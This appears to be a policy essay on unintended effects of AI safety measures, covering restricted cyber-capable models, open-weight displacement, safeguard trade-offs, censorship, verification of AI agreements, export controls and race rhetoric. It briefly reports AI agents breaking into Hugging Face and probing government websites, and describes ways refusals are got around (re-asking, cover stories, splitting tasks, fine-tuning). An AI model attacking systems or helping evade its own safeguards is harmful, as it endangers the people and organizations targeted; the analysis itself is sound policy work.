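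Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. This could mean the gap has stopped shrinking, but AISI and Epoch used different tests. The lag also varies by skill, and in May Epoch AI put it at four months for general capability.

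Open models may be less capable than their public test scores suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the American and British testing institutes found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

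An attacker who settles for a weaker model can get less effective safeguards and lower prices. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, and AISI got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. A full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For some attacks, many cheap attempts may make up for a lower chance of success on each.

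AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems. A six-month limit can therefore be worthwhile even if every attacker has an equivalent model afterwards. Its value depends on what defenders repair in the meantime.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made this argument for buying time on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. People with no formal security training could sometimes use it to produce working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

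Anthropic gave a group of launch partners access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. It also extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would not deploy them safely. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls this kind of arrangement differential access.

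Before the end of the month, Anthropic was investigating reports that a small group of users had accessed the model without permission through a third party's computing environment, according to Live Science's *Claude Mythos explained*. Widening access to help more defenders makes it harder to keep attackers out, because each organization that joins a limited-access program adds people and systems through which someone could get in.

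People can also use false identities to get around a limit. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which could be used to train their own models. The accusation came before the Mythos announcement and involved models that Anthropic sold to the public. Moonshot later released Kimi K3. A model that only vetted organizations can use is harder to copy this way, so a limit might also make open-weight models lag further behind.

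OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on April 23, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end. Attackers who couldn't get Mythos Preview might now get similar help from GPT-5.5, if they could get past OpenAI's safeguards.

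Anthropic kept access limited but extended Glasswing to about 150 new organizations. In June it offered a successor, Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 then became unavailable until the US government lifted export controls and Anthropic restored access for some American organizations. The next version, Mythos 5.1, was also limited to a small set of vetted organizations.

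### Did Anthropic overstate the danger?

If Mythos Preview was no better than models already on sale, limiting access to it prevented little misuse. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a skeptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. A month after the launch, security practitioners told Reuters journalist Vicens that policymakers had overreacted. One researcher with early access said that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle.

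AISI did get to evaluate the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up from earlier models, especially in multi-stage attacks. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi thought the model's hacking ability had crossed a threshold that made Glasswing necessary. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on the question.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) resolves much of the disagreement by separating two skills. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

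Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws is less clear. Epoch found that 21 notable organizations published 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was giving partners up to $100 million worth of usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its main advantage for defenders may be that it raises fewer false alarms than older models and judges the severity of flaws better.

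So the limit probably withheld a real advantage in writing exploits but a smaller one in finding flaws. Epoch's figure also allows a rough estimate of how long the limit could keep that advantage from others. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, ordinary progress would have brought closed models to its level in about November 2026. Open-weight models that trail closed ones by four to seven months would get there between March and June 2027, around a year after the announcement. Epoch's full interval widens that range to between November 2026 and December 2027. This assumes that open models stay the same distance behind the trend. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether they will match the recent jump.

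### What the limit caused

Several worrying events followed the announcement, but the limit was harmful only if things would have gone better had Anthropic released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. With a general release, the people who got in through a third party could have signed up themselves, so their access made the limit less effective but not harmful.

The announcement also can't have led OpenAI to develop GPT-5.5, since training must have started long before. It might have affected the release date, but the two events being 16 days apart is poor evidence of that.

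On May 11, Google announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover a previously unknown software flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. This would count as displacement if the group had wanted Mythos Preview and turned to another model because access was limited. Even then, the limit would have reduced the danger by keeping a stronger tool from the group. Publicity about AI hacking could also have encouraged such groups, which would be an attention hazard. But that effect would come from Anthropic's announcement of the model rather than the access limit, and releasing the model to everyone would hardly have prevented publicity.

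A more plausible side effect is that some defenders went without Mythos Preview. If attackers exploit a flaw that an excluded organization would have found and repaired with the model, the limit has induced that harm. In the earlier example, the limit blocked 100 attempts and 20 succeeded elsewhere. If excluded defenders would also have prevented 30 attacks with the model, the induced harm rises to 50 and the offset ratio to 0.5.

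### Defenders outside the trusted group

The harm to excluded defenders depends partly on how far the benefits of the trusted group's work spread. When a company in that group repairs a widely used browser or operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, including hospitals and small businesses that have never used the restricted model and couldn't have repaired the software themselves. This is a good reason to give access first to organizations that maintain widely used software. An excluded company gains much less if its main weakness is in a program that only it uses.

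More access wouldn't necessarily mean more repairs. Practitioners told Vicens that confirming which flaws were real, deciding which mattered most and fixing them without breaking anything was now harder than finding them. An organization that already has more reports than it can handle may gain little from a model that produces even more.

Repairs can also help attackers, as the honeypot study suggested. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A faster stream of repairs from a trusted group could therefore help attackers who have only a weaker, freely available model, unless updates also reach users faster.

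OpenAI divided access differently when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability, and it restricted the full capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Everyone else gets a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a program called Daybreak.

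Outsiders lose less under this arrangement than under Glasswing. A company outside Anthropic's program couldn't use Mythos Preview at all, whereas a company outside OpenAI's group can still use Astra to write and review ordinary code. But Astra's public version might not help it write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which is the step practitioners find hardest. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it could write such exploits.

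A refusal may also hinder honest users more than dishonest ones. A defender will probably describe the task openly and give up when the model refuses, while an attacker has more reason to invent a cover story or split the task into harmless-looking parts, as the spies who used Claude Code did in 2025. Checking users' identities would avoid some of this problem, but it favors large organizations with security and legal teams over a volunteer who maintains a small but important program.

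Excluded defenders can switch models just as attackers can. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Open-weight models reduce both the protection that an access limit provides and the harm it does to excluded defenders. Papadatos's argument suggests that the loss of protection is larger, at least for organizations that are slow to adapt.

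### Defenses that worsen another risk

A developer that doesn't want to restrict access can try to make the model itself safer, but training that reduces one kind of misuse may increase another. *From Defender to Devil?* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 published models that other researchers had modified with 12 kinds of defense. The models were all small and open, with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. The defenses were aimed at safety (mainly preventing harmful answers), fairness or privacy.

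The researchers compared each defended model with the same model before the defense. They used the same tests for all three risks, generated five answers to each question, and checked whether the differences were statistically significant. The table lists some of the significant effects on risks the defense was not meant to address.

| Aim of the defense | Models | Effects on other risks |
|---|---|---|
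| Safety | 5 | Leaks of private information rose in four models, by 3% to 52%; recognition of stereotypes worsened in three and improved in two |
| Fairness | 4 | Resistance to misuse worsened in all four, by 9% to 72%; leaks rose in all four, by 18% to 71% |
| Privacy | 5 | Resistance to misuse worsened in four, by 2% to 45%, and improved slightly in one; four refused more harmless requests |

These percentages are relative, so they can make small changes look large. A 71% rise in leaks might mean a rise from 2% of answers to 3.4%. The percentages also can't be added together, because a leaked email address and a biased answer do different kinds of harm.

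The largest increase in misuse risk came from a defense that edited a Llama 2 model to reduce gender bias. The edit modestly lowered the model's preference for stereotypical sentences, from 71.9% to 69.3%, but its resistance to misuse worsened by 72%. However, Meta hadn't trained the original model to refuse harmful requests, so it had few safeguards to lose.

Retraining itself may be the problem, rather than fairness or privacy. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that further training on ordinary, harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards. Meng and colleagues compared defended models only with the originals, so they can't separate the effect of a defense from that of retraining in general. They did find individual neurons in the models that push two risks in opposite directions. The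 activity of these neurons mostly changed in line with the models' behavior, which suggests but doesn't prove that they caused the change.

The study also left out filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, which large developers use heavily. A filter doesn't change the model, so it can't disturb the model's other safeguards in this way. The findings matter most for open-weight models, whose developers have to build safety into the weights because users can leave out a filter.

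### Safeguards that serve a censor

The bad principal problem applies to safeguards too, because a model's owner can use them to suppress legitimate information. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann of LMU Munich argue this in a position paper that won an award at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, and LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026) summarizes their argument. A developer can remove a subject from the training data, reward the model for avoiding it, forbid it in the model's standing instructions, or filter it out of the answers. These methods hide a massacre that a government wants people to forget as effectively as they hide bomb-making instructions.

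Ball and Hackemann's main examples are Chinese. DeepSeek's models don't freely answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, and researchers have observed another model, Yi-large, filtering out critical content while writing an answer. China's internet regulator requires developers to ensure their models give "safe" answers. Private companies can also slant a model's answers, and Ball and Hackemann point to the debates about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

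These examples show that censors use the methods, but not how much safety research has increased censorship. The Chinese government censored the internet long before chatbots existed and would have demanded the same of chatbots. Without good methods for controlling a model, it might have banned chatbots or required crude lists of forbidden words. Better methods could benefit people by letting them use a chatbot they otherwise couldn't have. They could also make censorship harder to notice, since a smooth but incomplete answer is less obvious than a blocked page.

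This problem is most acute in research on resisting jailbreaks. A model that reliably withstands a terrorist's attempts to get around its rules will also withstand a student's attempts to learn about Tiananmen if those rules also censor the topic. Ball and Hackemann recommend tests that detect what a model withholds, and they want users to be able to find out. This remedy seems to have few side effects, because publishing a method for detecting censorship gives a terrorist little help.

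They also recommend a diverse range of AI developers, so that no government or small group of companies controls what people can learn. This remedy is harder to combine with access limits. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. This was possible because DeepSeek had published the weights, which also let other people remove safeguards against weapons and hacking. A government that banned open-weight models to stop displaced misuse would make this kind of retraining much harder.

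## Harmful responses from governments and political opponents

A government may respond badly to another country's safety measure, even one meant as reassurance. If a country slows its AI development, a rival may see a chance to overtake it. If the country guards its data centers more heavily, the rival may suspect it of preparing for a conflict. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. The other states arm in response, and all sides can end up in more danger even if none wanted a conflict.

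Proposals for joint restraint meet similar suspicion. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argued that China knows it is behind in AI models and hardware, so it gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. Anyone who believes this will treat a Chinese proposal for restraint as a trick. A Chinese official could equally suspect that an American proposal was meant to preserve the American lead.

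### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections seem to offer a way out, because a state that can check its rival's behavior doesn't have to trust it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explained why states seldom accept them. In their model, state A rewards state B for not arming. B can cheat by secretly investing in weapons at a cost of k, and in each period the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. Ignoring the small discount for delay, B keeps the agreement if

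[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

S is the amount the two sides save by having an agreement, and it limits the reward A can offer. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished B.

Suppose S is 10, k is 1 and λ is 10%. B keeps the agreement if A would detect at least 22% of failed attempts when G is 40, or at least 44% when G is 60. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. There is also a security requirement, because inspectors may learn things that would help A attack B or win an arms race. If they learn too much, A does better by breaking the agreement. Suppose this happens once inspections can detect 35% of failed attempts. Inspections that detect between 22% and 35% can then support an agreement when G is 40, but no level of inspection can when G is 60, because A would break the agreement before inspections reached the 44% needed to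 deter B.

When the two states in the model can't reach an agreement, it is because inspectors would learn more than whether B is arming. If inspections revealed only that, B would open every site, and the two states could always reach an agreement, however much B gained by cheating.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the access to overthrow it. As a result, the inspections never convinced other governments that the programs had ended for good, and these governments' doubts contributed to the American invasion in 2003. The doubts had some basis, since Iraq planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended.

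Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Together with the Cold War, these cases cover almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that arming, because each negotiation also had other obstacles, and some earlier scholars considered domestic politics the most important one.

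### Inspecting AI data centers

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe applied the argument to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. AI is harder to inspect because civilian and military uses look alike and often share systems. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would expose military or commercial secrets.

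*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a narrower agreement, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computing and let monitors check it. A large training run is fairly easy to notice because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of power. But monitors could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Better analysis would help them detect cheating, but also infer secrets from harmless-looking records, such as a laboratory's schedule from its pattern of chip use. A country that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads its rival to demand more access.

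How much doubt a government accepts is also a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have less reason to fear invasion than Iraq did. In the same volume as Vaynman and Volpe, James Fearon argues that advanced AI won't make it safe to invade a country with well-protected nuclear forces. Either government therefore has less to lose by admitting inspectors than Saddam did, but inspections could still expose it to theft, sabotage or a disadvantage in a war over Taiwan.

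Governments could also limit what inspectors see by building AI data centers away from other data centers and military sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends. There are precedents for managing the remaining risk. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that states have accepted video cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs, with many precautions. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, verifying data centers seems possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It would need special hardware in the data centers and a facility that both sides have checked, where they could run computations without revealing the data.

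Those techniques remain largely untested against a determined state. Daley notes that researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but this is far from a working system. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that if partners build the system together, one of them could hide a back door in the shared infrastructure. The trade-off is probably easier to manage if an agreement covers only the largest training runs rather than all AI. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly considers control of AI in general unlikely but control of superintelligence perhaps feasible.

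### Would visible progress invite sabotage?

Even without inspections, news of a breakthrough might provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect rivals to sabotage its projects, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and thought the threat could deter reckless projects. If they are right, a disclosure law that reveals a breakthrough could help provoke such an attack.

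Several analysts doubt that states would act this way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, but think either might take the risk if it saw that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Karl Mueller suggests in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that China might also prefer to let American companies go first and copy them. Sabotage would then destroy the work China hoped to steal.

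Secrecy wouldn't necessarily be safer. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals have. A state might attack because it wrongly believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Mueller stresses that such beliefs matter more than the real capabilities. Transparency can correct false beliefs, but he warns that it can also make an attack easier.

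Suppose a rival that has to guess about a developer's progress has a 4% chance of attacking in a given year, and an attack would do 10 units of damage. The expected damage is 0.4. If transparency halves the chance by reassuring the rival, but raises the damage to 15 by revealing where to strike, the expected damage falls to 0.3. In this invented example, transparency increases the expected damage only if it more than doubles the damage from an attack. A developer can therefore do some good by publishing its general progress while keeping details about sites and staff secret. Mueller also favors spare capacity and better ways of identifying attackers, because these protect a country without threatening anyone.

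### Chip export controls and China's self-sufficiency

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The official reasons were mainly military, but some supporters also defend the controls on safety grounds. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully.

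US export controls on chips seem to have slowed Chinese AI developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money. In June 2025 a US official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sold. That August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

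Chinese models still stayed close to American ones. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best American model's lead in a popular user ranking fell from about 9% in January 2024 to under 2% in February 2025. Vaynman and Volpe cite DeepSeek's progress as a sign that the controls can't prevent rough parity. But the controls may still have had an effect, since the gap might have closed completely without them.

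China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the US export controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. The controls probably strengthened the drive by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

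In July 2025 the Trump administration relaxed the controls, saying it would let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Within weeks China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying it. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200, but in August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-center revenue from China in its forecast, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). Beijing evidently didn't want its companies to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off again.

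The dispute over tracking suggests that efforts to verify an AI agreement could also meet distrust. A country may suspect that hardware meant to prove how it uses its chips would let an enemy spy on it or turn the chips off. Monitoring is also easier while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so export controls could make a later agreement harder to verify if they help China build a separate supply chain.

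Whether that harm outweighs the benefit depends on what American developers do with the extra time. If they use a six-month lead to test and secure their models, the controls could prevent a lot of harm. If they spend it racing each other, the safety benefit is small, and even a modest increase in mistrust could make the controls do more harm than good.

### When governments want a restricted model

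Governments may also object to limits set by companies in their own country. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day, though it said the agreement contained similar limits. A careful developer that restricts its models can therefore lose influence over a powerful customer without reducing what that customer can do.

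Limits on who may use a model can make governments compete for access. A model that finds software flaws can help a government protect its own systems or break into another's, so officials have reason to want it before their rivals get it. Britain's AI Security Institute got to test Claude Mythos Preview, but a country without such an institute has less to offer Anthropic in return for access. US export controls later interrupted access to Mythos 5, which showed that a company may not have the final say over who can use its model. Allies that have planned their defenses around an American model could lose it because of a US government decision.

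Limiting other governments' access to a model gives them a reason to fund their own or adopt open-weight ones. The limit is responsible for the resulting harm only if they wouldn't have done so anyway, and many already wanted national AI industries. Sharing repaired software and lists of software flaws with allies would reduce their need for the model.

### Talk of a race

Warnings about powerful AI can have a similar effect by convincing governments that they have to get it first. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. It creates a climate of fear that makes it harder to discuss how to develop AI well, and it could start a real race. That race would make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety, and winning it could concentrate power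 in a few hands.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) first sets out the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence as a game between two states. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But the paper argues that this game leaves out how much racing endangers the state that does it.

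Suppose that danger makes racing worth 1.5 less to a state. Racing is then worth 2.5 if its rival holds back and 0.5 if its rival races, while holding back is still worth 3 and 0. Each state now does best by copying its rival, so it should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to race, and race if it thinks the chance is higher. Rhetoric that raises its estimate from 40% to 60% could therefore start a race between two states that both preferred to avoid one. In the original game, such rhetoric would change nothing because both states would race anyway. The figures are only illustrative.

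American politicians now routinely describe AI development as a race with China. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, and the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. Companies also use the race to argue against rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's claim that restricting the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China. But Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

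It is hard to say how much of this rhetoric comes from safety advocates. The two countries were rivals long before modern chatbots, and companies seeking investment have their own reasons to promise enormous power. But warning that the first country to build superintelligence could rule the world gives governments a reason to hurry, whatever the warning's purpose. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AI will do for its military. Safety advocates could apply the same advice by emphasizing that a developer might lose control of its AI, which would harm the winning country too.

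### Does activism polarize people?

Campaigns for AI safety may also turn the subject into a party issue, so that one side opposes safeguards because the other supports them. Research on other movements suggests that tactics affect public support. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports experiments in which extreme protests, such as blocking highways, reduced support for a movement. But radical protest can also increase support for moderate groups. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found that when the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in 2022, people who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organization.

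American opinion on AI safety did not divide neatly by party in 2025. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Opposition among wealthy and powerful people is easier to find. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. It later campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favor.

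The RAISE Act clearly helped make Bores a target, but this isn't strong evidence of polarization. Companies often fight rules that would cost them money, even when people propose them politely. The backlash would count as induced harm only if it blocked safeguards that would have existed without the campaign, such as an agreement both parties had been about to support.

### The calls for a slower pace in autumn 2026

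In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to develop ways to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation.

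Trump rejected the idea within two days, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

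Trump's government took some safety steps in the same weeks. On September 25, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). That day he also vowed never to "stifle" AI. In October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

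The calls probably didn't cause Trump's opposition to slowing down. His administration had already made winning the race its policy in 2025, and in December of that year he signed an order to challenge state AI laws. But the calls may have led him to state his position more firmly, which could do harm later because a president who has publicly promised never to hold AI back will find it more embarrassing to change course after an accident.

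The calls don't deserve much credit for the US–China dialogue either. By August, the Institute for Progress was recommending ways to use the government's existing AI dialogue with China. The two countries had also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. September's calls might have made AI a higher priority at the summit, but trade and military tensions were also reasons to talk.

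A link to the accord is more plausible. The accord's external auditors resemble the outside evaluators Amodei had proposed less than three weeks earlier, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit such evaluators. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and probed US government websites during the summer. These incidents would have given the companies and the White House reasons to act even if nobody had called for a slower pace.

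Uncertainty from domestic changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can enable arms control, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Trump's public refusal to slow AI therefore doesn't rule out a limited deal with China, especially one he can present as protecting an American lead.

The accord could still do harm if it takes the place of a law. Legislators may feel less need to act if they believe companies are already policing themselves, and a company can leave a voluntary agreement when the race becomes close. Amodei was still asking for binding rules on November 30, when he announced Anthropic's pause. Congress probably wouldn't have passed such rules in 2026 even without the accord, because the president had opposed slowing AI all year. But if it would have, the accord had the side effect of preventing them.

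## Anticipating side effects before a measure takes effect

Legislators have to judge a draft rule before they can see how rivals, attackers or other governments react to it. A plausible theory and satisfied participants can both mislead them, as shown by two American programs for young people that seem to have harmed people they were supposed to help. Researchers detected the harm only because they compared participants with similar people who hadn't taken part.

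### Two programs that harmed young people

In 1935 Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts to test whether a friendly adult could keep boys out of crime. His staff rated 650 boys aged 5 to 13 on 142 characteristics and matched them in pairs (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, *Cohort Profile*, 2022). A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counselor. Counselors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camps and advised their families. The other boys got no special services. Wartime shortages reduced the sample to 253 pairs in 1942, and the program ended in 1945.

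At first the program seemed to have no effect. By 1948, 96 of the 325 treated boys had appeared in court, compared with 92 of the untreated boys. By 1956, courts had convicted 107 of the remaining 253 treated men of a serious crime, compared with 95 of their untreated counterparts. Chance could explain both differences.

The criminologist McCord (1978) traced nearly all the men in middle age and found worse results. The treated men were more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have a stress-related disorder such as high blood pressure, and to have died before 35. Among men with a criminal record, the treated ones were more likely to have reoffended. Yet about two thirds of the treated men felt that the program had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), and most remembered their counselors fondly. They could be right about their counselors'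 kindness without knowing how their lives would have gone otherwise.

Nobody is sure how the program did harm. McCord came to suspect the summer camps, where boys inclined to get into trouble may have encouraged one another. But counselors chose which boys went, and they may have sent the more troubled ones. The harm may also be overstated. Before the program started, the untreated boys looked slightly better on 19 of 20 measures. McCord also compared the groups on many outcomes, so some differences could be due to chance. Welsh and colleagues followed the men to about age 90 and found no significant difference in when the two groups had died.

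The evidence against the prison visits known as Scared Straight is stronger, because researchers tested them repeatedly. In the 1970s, men serving life sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began describing prison to visiting teenagers in brutal detail, hoping to scare them away from crime. An Oscar-winning documentary reported that nearly all of the 17 teenagers it followed had stopped breaking the law. The criminologist James Finckenauer then compared 46 teenagers who visited Rahway with 35 who didn't. Within six months, 41% of the visitors and 11% of the others had committed a new offense, though his random assignment of teenagers to the two groups had partly broken down.

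Anthony Petrosino and colleagues later reviewed nine randomized trials of such visits, with nearly 1,000 participants. In the seven trials with usable figures, the visits raised the odds of a new offense by about 70%. If 40% of a group would have reoffended without a visit, about 53% would do so after one. In one trial, in southern Illinois, the participants, parents and teachers all supported the tours. Yet 17% of the boys who took part had contact with the police afterward, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Many places kept running such visits after researchers published the results.

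### What famous failures can and can't tell us

These programs are famous because their results were so surprising, and McCord (2003) chose the programs she discussed because careful trials had found them harmful. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often programs backfire. McCord still makes a good case for testing when she argues that every social program needs a credible evaluation because any of them might have "possibly toxic effects".

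*Learning from Behavioural Changes That Fail* (Osman, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) has the same difficulty. It covers 65 studies of failed attempts to change behavior, found by searching for words such as "backfire" and "boomerang". Osman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true failure rate. It would be 10% if researchers had published 650 comparable studies in total, and 1% if they had published 6,500. Researchers may also leave failures unpublished, which would make the true rate higher.

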